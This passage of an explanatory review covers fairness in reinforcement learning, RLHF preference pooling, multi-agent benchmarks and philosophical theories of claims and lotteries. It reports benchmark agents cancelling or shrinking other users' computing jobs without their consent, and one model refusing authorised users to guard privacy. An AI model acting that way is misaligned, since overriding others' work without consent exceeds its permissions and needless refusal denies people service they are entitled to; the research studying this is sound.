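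Adema and colleagues also built a test with 100 simulated people, each with three memberships in five groups. At every step the agent, acting as a government, chooses one of seven ways to divide a unit of reward among the groups. Groups that have received more than average tend to get better options later, so early advantages grow. An agent trained on records of random choices came close to a policy designed to treat the groups fairly, but one trained on records of a government that always favoured the first group did not. In the four rooms, records in which 80 per cent of visits went to one goal also led to less equal results, although training on Nash welfare still corrected part of the bias. This is a serious limitation when an institution has neglected some people, because its records contain little evidence about how to serve them better.

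### Adjusting a finished policy

QFair, the method that Siddique and colleagues propose for inference-time alignment, starts with an agent that somebody has already trained to maximise total reward. It leaves that agent unchanged and trains a second network to score each action by its effect on Gini welfare. When the agent runs, QFair combines the two:

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(λ × welfare score)

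The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The operator can raise λ to give fairness more influence. To train the second network, the engineers record runs of the original agent with some random actions mixed in. They label each step with the users' running totals and the change in Gini welfare it produced. With weights of 2 and 1, for example, going from (0, 0) to (1, 0) raises welfare from 0 to 1, and going on to (1, 1) raises it to 3. The two changes, 1 and 2, add up to the final welfare of 3.

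The changes always add up to the welfare of that run's final totals, so a network trained to predict their average learns expected welfare. Siddique and colleagues reject that target earlier in the paper, but here they describe the two targets as equivalent. For Gini welfare, they are equivalent only if the same ordering of users from worst off to best off fits every run.

The experiments use a different target from QFair's training objective. They average each user's returns over 100 runs and then apply the Gini formula. An agent that served one randomly chosen user in each run would do well on this test but badly on the training objective, so the welfare scores can't show whether individual runs became fairer.

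Siddique and colleagues tested QFair on the otters and abalone, on gathering three resources in a maze of four rooms, and on harvesting four crops that regrow at different speeds. They compared it with the original agents and with agents trained on Gini welfare from the start. These are the averages for agents that use PPO, a common training algorithm:

| Test | Training | Total reward | Coefficient of variation | Least-collected resource |
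|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | total reward | 290 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Maze | total reward, then QFair | 296 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Maze | Gini welfare | 280 | 0.29 | 57 |
| Crops | total reward | 700 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Crops | total reward, then QFair | 804 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Crops | Gini welfare | 483 | 0.28 | 52 |

QFair reduced the variation without lowering the total, but it barely increased the least-collected resource. A single crop still made up 90 per cent of the harvest. Gini training greatly raised the lowest return, but it lowered the total by about 3 per cent in the maze and 31 per cent with the crops. It was also unreliable, since the least-collected crop stayed close to zero with two other training algorithms. QFair did better with the otters and abalone, where it produced the lowest variation of all the methods and the largest minimum populations.

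The difference probably comes from how far ahead an agent must plan. QFair's second network predicts what will happen if the original agent carries on after the next step, occasionally acting at random. Protecting abalone can help immediately, but a step towards a distant crop is useless if the original agent is likely to turn back. QFair also can't introduce an action that the original agent never takes.

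### Adding fairness to each agent's own reward

The methods described so far train one agent that acts for everybody. When each party has its own agent, engineers can instead change each agent's reward, for example with the Fehr and Schmidt formula. In that formula, α is the penalty per unit for being behind and β is the penalty per unit for being ahead.

Suppose two agents fish in the same lake. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one overfishes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both overfish, each gets 1. Without a penalty, overfishing is better for each agent whatever the other does. With the penalty, overfishing while the other holds back is worth 5 − 5β. If β is above 0.4, this is less than 3, so each agent has a reason to hold back as long as the other does.

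Overfishing together also remains stable, because an agent that held back alone would get −5α instead of 1. A stronger dislike of being behind therefore makes this bad outcome harder to leave. The penalty is zero when both agents get 1 and when both get 3, so it doesn't help the agents move from the first outcome to the second. A single agent in charge of both boats would choose (3, 3) under any of the welfare functions in this section, and even under the plain sum.

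A penalty for being behind can also reward an agent for destroying what another agent has. Suppose the penalty's weight α is 1, one agent has 2 and the other has 8. The first agent's adjusted reward is 2 − 6 = −4. If it gives up 1 unit to destroy 3 of the other agent's, the amounts become 1 and 5, and its adjusted reward rises to 1 − 4 = −3, even though both agents now have less.

Adding up the two agents' adjusted rewards doesn't necessarily solve this. The sum equals a Gini score with a weight of 1 + α + β on the worse-off agent and 1 − α − β on the better-off one. With α = 1 and β = 0.8, the values from Saito's example, the second weight is −0.8, so a trainer could increase the sum by harming the better-off agent. For two agents, α and β have to add up to less than 1 to prevent this.

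The penalty must also use running totals, or it will penalise agents for taking turns. Agents also need information about one another. Siddique and colleagues mention a decentralised method by Jiechuan Jiang and Zongqing Lu that uses a gossip algorithm, in which agents pass information to their neighbours.

### Who the users are

Many of these papers mention patients, customers or citizens when they explain why fairness matters. Their experiments mostly involve something else:

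| Test | What counts as a user |
|---|---|
| Taxi | routes |
| Gathering and harvesting | kinds of resource or crop |
| Conservation | sea otters and abalone |
| Advertising | products |
| Four rooms | goals |
| Robots | speed, energy use and height |
| Government | 100 simulated people |

The mathematics is the same whether a number stands for Ann's health or a robot's speed, so these tests can show whether a method equalises a list of numbers, but not that equalising them is fair. No one is treated unfairly when an agent collects more gems than gold. Impartiality, which all these welfare functions assume, is plausible for two patients with equal claims but has no obvious justification for speed and energy use.

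Different kinds of goal also lack a common scale, so the experimenters have to create one. In the robot tests, they rescaled each reward so that the lowest value in the records became 0 and the highest became 1. The choice of unit doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks outcomes, but the choice of zero can. Nash welfare ranks (2, 3) above (1, 5), because 2 × 3 is more than 1 × 5. If 3 is added to every return, the order reverses, because 5 × 6 is less than 4 × 8. The lowest value in a set of records can therefore change which policy counts as fairer.

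The experimenters or their training programs also set how much priority the worse off got. Fan and colleagues adopted Nash welfare as a compromise between total reward and maximin, *FairDICE* tried several degrees of priority, and Siddique and colleagues left the choice to whoever deploys the agent, who may not be one of the parties receiving the rewards. A hospital deploying such an agent could set the Gini weights for its patients without asking any of them how much equality they want or what they would give up for it.

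## Language models that serve many people: pooled ratings and one agent per user

Companies that train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn what people want mostly by asking them which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects many of these comparisons, fits a reward model that scores every answer, and trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model usually gets no information about who made each comparison, so it gives each answer one score for all raters, even when they disagree.

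Other systems give each user a separate agent that pursues only that user's goals. This avoids merging the users' wishes into one score, but the agents still have to share calendars, budgets and other resources that can't satisfy everybody.

### What pooling does to a minority

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a rater's choice between answers a and b depends on the difference between their scores:

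P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If two thirds of the comparisons favour *a*, the best-fitting difference is log 2, or about 0.69. The formula treats disagreement as random error around a single shared opinion. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters differ for reasons the data don't record, the fitted scores rank the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, provided the data are unlimited and cover every pair equally often. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

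Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families, say 80 per cent, and have little interest in the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose three possible answers have these values for the two groups:

| Answer | Value to high-income students (80%) | Value to low-income students (20%) | Borda count | Average value |
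|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Campus visits | 9 | 9 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Pell Grant | 8 | 100 | 0.2 | 26.4 |

The pooled scores rank the Pell Grant last, although its average value is by far the highest. A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much, so a difference of one point for a rich student counts as much as a difference of 90 for a poor one. A utilitarian sum would have served the poor students well here. Raters who hardly care may choose less consistently, so the data can contain some information about the strength of preferences, but a mild preference that most people hold consistently still looks like a strong one.

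In this case nobody has to lose, because the chatbot could ask about a student's finances before it answers. The conflict is harder to avoid when one decision affects everybody, or when the system can't tell its users apart.

The Borda count isn't majority rule either. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A's count is 0.6. But B's count is 0.7, because 40 per cent prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. If the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The pooled ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the raters saw. Raters can also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.4 and A wins.

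Sometimes no set of scores fits the ratings. Suppose there are three equal groups of raters, and from best to worst, the first ranks the answers A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To fit these majorities, A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible because the three differences must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score. This treats the groups evenly, but it predicts an even split on each pair, where the raters divide two to one.

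A more capable reward model may encounter more of these cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from treating different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the model represents answers in more detail. The second comes from preferences that no single score can fit. It tends to grow with detail, because distinguishing more answers also exposes more of the disagreements about them. In the paper's experiments, which included three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

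### Whether the larger group takes everything

The answers users receive also depend on how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two answers with almost equal support. A language model that only maximises the pooled reward will always give the slightly more popular answer, and if a few raters change their minds, it will switch to always giving the other one.

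Developers usually soften this by subtracting a penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose the original model gives the two answers equally often and 60 per cent of raters prefer the first. With a penalty of strength β, training makes the odds of the first answer against the second equal to (0.6/0.4) raised to the power 1/β. If β is 1, the model gives the first answer 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, it gives that answer 98 per cent of the time. The choice of β, which engineers may see as a technical matter, can therefore decide whether a 40 per cent minority has proportional influence or almost none.

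This also reconciles two descriptions of RLHF that seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues describe RLHF without a penalty as picking the Borda winner outright. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that pooled RLHF has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as drawing a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. They assume the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities its scores imply, which corresponds to a β of 1. They also assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's measurable features, and that users ask the same mix of questions the raters saw.

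Drawing a rater at random gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the ratings but, like the Borda count, ignores how strongly raters feel. It would still choose essay advice over the Pell Grant four times in five. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the resulting loss of total welfare has no upper limit, and that it is worst when a minority's strong preference conflicts with a majority's weak one.

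### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tried to measure what pooling costs each group. They define a group's alignment gap as the difference between the reward it could get from a model trained for that group alone and the reward it gets from the pooled model. Their theorem, which they call an impossibility result, says that

gap ≥ C × ε(1 − η) / β²

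where η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, β is the strength of the penalty and C depends on technical features of the model. If a group's share falls from one half to one tenth, the guaranteed part of its gap rises by 80 per cent.

The theorem's name slightly overstates its result. If two groups would want different models, no single model can close the gap for both, however the developer trains it. The theorem adds that, under pooling, the unavoidable part of the gap is larger for small and distinctive groups. Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-2, an early language model, and a collection of film reviews. Most raters wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. The pooled model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

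Their remedy begins with an algorithm that sorts raters into groups by their choices and fits a separate reward model to each group. Training then maximises the lowest of the groups' expected rewards. This is maximin applied to expectations, so fairness here means protecting the worst-off group. *MPO* (2025) relates this rule to the more familiar weighted sum of the groups' rewards. The maximin objective equals that sum when the weights are always chosen to make it as low as possible.

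Maximin needs score levels that can be compared between groups, as with the two kidney patients' scales, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Pairwise ratings therefore can't determine which group is worst off, and each group's zero point has to be set some other way, such as by a convention in the software.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) make this worry more specific in *SharedRep-RLHF*. They prove that, in their version of the problem, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most widely. That group may just have mild preferences and find many answers about equally good, so the system is not necessarily treating it badly.

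Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the method works less well for small minorities. The maximin objective ignores group size, but a smaller group supplies fewer comparisons, so its reward model is less accurate. The model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a minority of 10 per cent supplies 1,000 and the majority 9,000, so the limit on the minority's error is about three times as large. When they repeated the film review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities, the minority's results got worse, and the two groups came close to parity only when the minority was at least about 20 per cent.

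Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the maximin objective and improves the estimates. It assumes that groups disagree about some things but share many preferences, such as a dislike of false answers. The program learns a common set of traits from everyone's ratings, and uses each group's ratings only to learn how much that group cares about each trait. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and short dialogues. It raised the win rate (how often its answers beat a competitor's) by up to 20 per cent over MaxMin-RLHF. The gain will be smaller for a minority that has little in common with anyone else.

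### Influence in proportion to numbers

Under maximin, a group of 1 per cent has the same claim to protection as a group of 50 per cent. Kim and colleagues propose a different standard, population-proportional alignment, under which a group's influence should match its size. The difference can be large. Suppose 80 per cent of users value answer A at 10 and answer B at 0, while the other 20 per cent value B at 5 and A at 0:

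| Aim | How often the model gives B | Expected value for each majority user | Expected value for each minority user | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | never | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Proportional influence | 20% | 8 | 1 | 6.6 |
| Maximin | 67% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Maximin gives the minority its way two thirds of the time, and would do so even if the minority were a single person. It also makes the two groups equally satisfied here, because each can gain only at the other's expense. The party that gains less each time gets its way more often, as with Ben's less valuable computer hours.

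Kim and colleagues' standard applies to groups of people who share a favourite answer. If a share w of the population ranks an answer first, the model must give that answer with a probability of at least α × w. When α is 1, the probability of each answer equals the share of people who rank it first. A random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides, achieves this.

No method that uses only pairwise comparisons can reproduce a random dictatorship for every population, because different populations can produce identical data. If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie. Every comparison is also a tie if half rank them B, A, C and the other half rank them C, A, B. But a random dictatorship would choose B half the time in the second population and never in the first, where B is nobody's favourite.

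The ratings narrow down which populations could have produced them. For example, the share of people who rank an answer first can't be larger than the smallest share who prefer it to any one alternative. Kim and colleagues work out the set of possible populations and choose a policy that stays close to it. They also limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, since no misreport can make the group's favourite answer certain unless the group is the whole population.

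The standard depends only on first choices. Suppose half the users value three answers at 10, 9 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 9 and 10. Perfect proportionality means giving each extreme answer half the time, which is worth 5 on average to every user. The middle answer would be worth 9 to every user, but it is never given because it is nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable version that gives up some proportionality to favour an answer that beats every other in pairwise votes. In this example the middle answer only ties with each extreme, but it would win both votes if slightly less than half the users preferred each extreme to it.

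### Equal accuracy and guaranteed minimums

Other researchers measure fairness by how well a reward model predicts each group's choices. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters, each of whom preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The raters made 971 comparisons of answers to 20 prompts. The researchers trained one reward model on all the ratings. For comparison, they used a program to sort the ratings into three clusters and fitted a separate model to each.

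| Group | Accuracy with one model | Accuracy with separate models |
|---|---|---|
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Everyone | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Every group gained, so this was not levelling down, but the group that had been best served became the worst served.

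Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the original gap to majorities dominating minorities, but their simulation can't show that because each taste had exactly 20 raters, despite the labels. The pooled model was also right less than half the time. The experiment shows that one simple model can't learn three conflicting tastes, not that it learns the most common one. The researchers also stopped after training the reward model, so no language model learned to write differently for the three groups.

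Wojtowicz and colleagues instead maximise total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor. They measure each person's welfare relative to a model that picks between answers at random, so a floor of zero means that nobody does worse than they would under that model. Raising the floor as high as possible leads to maximin.

The solution is again a weighted sum of utilities. Everyone starts with an ordinary weight, and the program adds extra weight only for people who would otherwise fall below the floor. These weights depend on the whole population, because a change in some people's preferences can mean that someone else needs extra weight to reach the floor. The objective therefore responds to conflicts between people, even though its final form is a weighted sum.

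Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to ratings of language model answers by 2,387 people. When they maximised total welfare, some people were worse off than with random answers. The same happened under pooled RLHF and when a randomly drawn rater decided. With a floor on each person's welfare, nobody fell below it, but average welfare declined as the floor rose. A few people whose preferences conflicted with almost everyone else's accounted for most of that decline.

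How well the floors protect people depends on how accurate the utilities are. The program infers how much people care from how predictably they choose, so it protects them against answers they reliably reject, which may not be the answers that would harm them most.

### A separate agent for each user

If each user has their own agent, no one has to decide in advance how to weigh one user against another. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how well this works when users share something scarce. They ran five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios, usually 20 times for each arrangement. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served all the users. In the others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message each other.

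The scenarios came from four settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget. In one case they needed 288 million tokens (units of text that a model produces) and had 100 million.
- Four programmers wanted to get their changes into a software release before a deadline, but the shared testing machines couldn't check all of them in time.
- Urgent patients called a clinic whose calendar was full, so each booking meant moving somebody else's routine appointment.
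- Groups of 4 to 16 people arranged a shared meal or trip, and one of them had a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

These are the results for Anthropic's two models. In the first two rows, 100 per cent is the best result that any plan could achieve:

| Setting | Score | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents with messages | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents with messages |
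|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | value of finished jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | value of changes included | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Without messages, the computing teams achieved only 7 per cent with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5. At the clinic, however, Opus 5 agents did better without messages, achieving 81.0 per cent compared with 69.5 per cent with messages in directly comparable runs. Clinic agents could read shared patient notes and a shared calendar, so they had another way to learn what the others were doing.

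These scores measure total benefit, so neither a low score nor a high one shows whether the shares are fair. If no researcher finishes a job, the result is terrible, but it is equal for everyone. In one of the software scenarios, the four changes need 130 minutes of testing and only 105 are available. The best plan drops one change, a fix to some examples in the documentation, so it scores 100 per cent and gives one user nothing. That user may have no complaint, since another of the changes closes a serious security hole, but the score would be the same if all four users had equally good claims and the value of their work differed only slightly.

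Paliskara and colleagues measured evenness separately in the ten computing scenarios with four users, using Jain's index, as *FairDICE* did. They left out runs in which all four users got nothing, because the index can't meaningfully describe those. Opus 5's results were more evenly spread across users than those of Sonnet 5 and the OpenAI models.

Total benefit and fair treatment came apart most clearly when agents interfered with each other. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba often stopped or shrank another user's jobs without that user's agent agreeing, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An objective that counted only the value of finished work would therefore have encouraged it. (Another language model judged whether an agent had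 agreed, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's.)

Many agents in the larger computing teams did nothing at all, unlike the two agents that overfished the same lake. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for one of the OpenAI models. Larger teams also lost value by using tokens on jobs that never finished.

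### One assistant with several users

A coordinator avoids some of these problems, but it has to handle users who disagree. Language models get little training in this because their training conversations normally have a single user. When several people take part, the software usually puts all their messages in the user role, with names attached.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models as assistants with several users. They describe the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities while obeying rules about authority and privacy. The tests fix the weights and rules in advance:

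| Test | How the assistant should treat users | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which instructions to follow | higher authority wins a conflict | 96.9 | 96.9 | 89.0 |
| Keeping restricted information private | only authorised users may see it | 91.1 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| Answering authorised requests | authorised users should get an answer | 84.1 | 60.4 | 92.9 |
| Arranging a meeting | every required person counts equally | 69.4 | 68.5 | 80.1 |

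When users' instructions conflicted, the models made more mistakes even after they had selected which user's instructions to follow. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2 per cent of instructions correctly when the users agreed and 86.8 per cent when they didn't. Longer conversations weakened privacy. Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol protected information almost perfectly, but partly by refusing people who had a right to it.

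A high score in these tests shows that an assistant can follow a policy about whose wishes count, but not whether the policy is fair. An assistant that always sides with the chief executive against an engineer passes the first test. Yang and colleagues describe the fixed hierarchy as a feature of the benchmark, not a recommendation, and leave how to weigh users' preferences to later work. The meeting test comes closest to measuring fairness, because a time that suits everyone but one required person counts as a failure. It was also the hardest test. Even the best model failed in a fifth of cases, either by reaching no agreement or by settling on a time that somebody couldn't make.

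In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had each of 20 models choose how to distribute a series of tasks among 12 recipients of unequal ability. They treated a task as a benefit, like a chance to work, and measured the inequality of the shares by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one recipient gets everything. They measured efficiency as successes relative to their cost. The overall score is (1 − Gini) × efficiency.

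| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS, the most efficient model | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5 (high), the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Always the recipient with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of the most efficient recipients so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

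Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models, and two simple rules outscored all of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but no model scored above 70 for efficiency, when a good utilitarian allocator could have reached about 122. The models produced a lot of inequality without much of the efficiency that was supposed to justify it.

Part of the reason was that some models relied on the ratings of recipients' general ability that every model received at the start. Several of the models that did poorly kept giving tasks to highly rated recipients whose results were mediocre. The models also received only the three most recent turns of the history at each step, which may have made it harder to learn from experience.

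The models' choices were easy to shift. Promising a reward for equal shares or threatening a penalty for unequal ones raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6 or 7 points. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to explain its choices in a single sentence lowered its equality from 0.59 to 0.45. All these models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones that may choose recipients better, but greater skill wouldn't settle how equal the shares should be. The recipients in the test were small language models, so nobody gained or lost a chance to work.

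### Wrong objective or poor coordination

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a failure would persist with perfect information and flawless execution. The Pell Grant's low score would persist, because the Borda theorem already assumes unlimited data. Collecting more ratings of the same kind can't help, so the developer has to ask different questions, keep the groups separate or combine the scores differently. MaxMin-RLHF's trouble with small minorities would disappear, because it comes from having too few of their ratings.

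Much of what went wrong with separate agents would disappear too. In the meal and trip scenarios, somebody had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but in about half of the runs that agent acted before the message reached its working context. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, without changing any agent's goal. Opus 5 agents then honoured the request in 73.1 per cent of these cases, compared with 45.5 per cent in a plain rerun.

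The software teams' notes told every agent to get the most valuable set of changes into the release, but the agents merged changes in an order that had little to do with value. When Paliskara and colleagues told Opus 5 agents the release manager's order of priority, the team reached 97 per cent of the best result in the hardest scenario, up from 65 per cent, without anyone in charge. At the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised Opus 5's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, higher than the coordinator managed without those instructions.

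The computing budget is harder to classify. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own, and every version of it improved the results. In teams of four and eight, a lead instructed to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator. But the two agents differed in objective as well as position. The coordinator was told to do its best for everyone, while the lead was warned not to start from equal shares, because "an even split that finishes nothing helps nobody". The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of having an agent in charge from the effect of giving less weight to equality.

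The warning is sound when a job is worth nothing until it is finished. If two researchers each need the whole night's budget, splitting it finishes neither job. Ranking the jobs by value gives the budget to the same researcher every night, even if the other's work is worth almost as much. Drawing lots or taking turns would finish one job a night and still give both researchers a chance.

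## Claims, envy and consent: what a list of utilities omits

Suppose Ann and Ben share a night's computing budget, and Ben's job finishes because Ann's stops halfway. Ann may have given up her slot as a favour, or Ben's agent may have cancelled her job without asking, as some agents did in the computing teams. If finishing counts as 1 and not finishing as 0, the utility vector for Ann and Ben is (0, 1) in both cases, so no function of the vector can rank one case above the other.

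A theft would usually upset Ann and lower her utility, but it doesn't have to. Suppose that in the first case Ann told Ben last month that he could have the slot and has since forgotten, while in the second she never offered it and never finds out what happened. Her experience tonight is the same in both cases. Her chances of finishing and her luck on earlier nights could match too, so recording expected and past utilities wouldn't distinguish the cases either.

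A utility vector can also omit what people deserve, even when nobody has done anything wrong. Piller imagines two colleagues who finish a shared task early, so one of them can go home. Suppose the first worked on it for nine hours and the second for one, and an afternoon off is worth the same to both. Sending the first home gives (1, 0) and sending the second home gives (0, 1), which every impartial welfare function scores equally. A designer could drop impartiality and give the first colleague nine times the weight, but would need a record of hours to set that weight, because the utilities don't contain it.

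### Claims and their strength

In Broome's theory of fairness, claims are owed to particular people and can come from needs, rights such as property rights, debts of gratitude, or several of these at once. Not every need creates a claim. In Piller's example, someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped, but on hardly anybody else.

People can agree that two patients have claims and still disagree about what the claims are to. If everyone has a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient's claim to a scarce treatment is stronger than an old patient's, but if everyone who is ill has a claim to treatment, their claims are equal. Knowing how much each patient would benefit doesn't settle which view is right.

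Broome thinks claims create two separate requirements. One is to satisfy them, and the more the better. The other is to satisfy them in proportion to their strength, and only this second requirement belongs to fairness. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes it as a formula:

Ann's share = amount of the good × (strength of Ann's claim ÷ total strength of all claims)

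If Ann's claim to 12 bushels of grain is twice as strong as Ben's, she should get 8 and he should get 4. A donor heart can't usefully be divided, so the same proportions become chances in a weighted lottery, ⅔ for Ann and ⅓ for Ben. Neither calculation uses anyone's utility, except where the size of a benefit affects the strength of a claim.

On this theory, discarding the kidney was perfectly fair but wrong overall, because it left both claims unsatisfied. Piller points out that people sometimes prefer to withhold a good. Two siblings who can't agree on a Sunday outing may each prefer staying home to a lottery the other might win, and two rival firms may both prefer that a public resource go to neither.

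Critics object that somebody can treat everyone equally and still treat them all unfairly. Suppose a lecturer marks every essay by rolling dice. Piller thinks the students' complaint is that the lecturer treated them unjustly, because nobody's work got proper attention. A student would have a complaint about fairness in Broome's sense if the lecturer assessed her essay properly and gave it a low mark, while everyone else had a chance of a lucky roll. Piller accepts that we can also call the dice unfair in ordinary speech, but he argues that we need some word for the comparative complaint, whatever we call the other one.

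### Why a lottery is second best

In the kidney case, Broome ranked a coin toss as less fair than discarding the kidney but fairer than simply handing it over, because a toss equalises chances but not results. He applies the same reasoning to groups of different sizes in *Kamm on fairness* (1998), where the choice is between saving one person and saving five others. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose, but that we should save the five without a toss, because the greater good overrides fairness. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, explains that the toss is fair because all six people have equally strong claims and it gives each of them the same chance.

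Philosophers disagree about what a chance of receiving a good contributes to fairness. On what Piller calls the fair-share account, a lottery divides an indivisible good by dividing the probability of getting it. Piller objects that when two people split a cake, nothing is left over, whereas a lottery gives each person half the probability and then also gives one of them the whole good. He thinks critics have wrongly attributed the fair-share account to Broome, who holds that a lottery partly satisfies the demands of fairness but does not partly satisfy anyone's claim. Broome's wording is partly responsible, since he calls a chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of a claim, and Sharadin and Lazenby both take the phrase literally.

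If a chance of winning is itself a small good, a designer can add its value to the loser's utility, but if giving people a chance is a way of treating them, the designer has to write an objective that scores the procedure.

### Weighted lotteries and their critics

The philosopher Brad Hooker finds weighted lotteries implausible. Suppose you need a medicine to save your life, and I need it to save my little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much, Broome's rule seems to require a lottery that gives me about a one in a thousand chance of winning. Hooker thinks it is completely fair to give you the medicine without a lottery.

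Piller replies that the example mixes fairness with the size of the benefit, and that the two colleagues make a better test. He agrees with Hooker that it would be unfair to let someone who did a tenth of the work win the afternoon off. But if one colleague did only slightly more than the other, he thinks a lottery is fairer than giving the afternoon to the harder worker. Hooker's rule of always satisfying the stronger claim would forbid that lottery.

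Broome's theory can accommodate both judgements, because a lottery has a cost as well as a benefit. It gives the weaker claimant a chance, but it risks leaving the stronger claim unsatisfied. To compare the two with numbers, suppose that leaving a claim unsatisfied is as unfair as the claim is strong:

| Strength of the two claims | Unfairness of the result if the stronger claimant gets the good | Expected unfairness of the result with a weighted lottery | Chance that the weaker claimant loses without a lottery |
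|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

With nearly equal claims, the lottery adds 0.01 to the expected unfairness of the result and preserves a chance of 0.49. With very unequal claims, it adds 0.08 and preserves a chance of 0.10. If losing a chance matters half as much as leaving an equally strong claim unsatisfied, the lottery is better in the first case and worse in the second. If it matters just as much, the lottery is better in both. Piller stresses that Broome's theory does not set this weight, so anyone who applies the theory has to choose it.

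Lazenby argues instead that fairness in the result always comes first, and that fairness from a lottery counts only when the results are equally fair. On this view, even a 51 to 49 difference is decisive. As with leximin, a single number can't in general represent such a strict priority. But Lazenby still regards a chance as a real, if minor, way of satisfying a claim. He objects that some philosophers, who think lotteries merely express respect for people's equal status, can't explain why it matters, when we hand out chances today, that somebody already had one yesterday.

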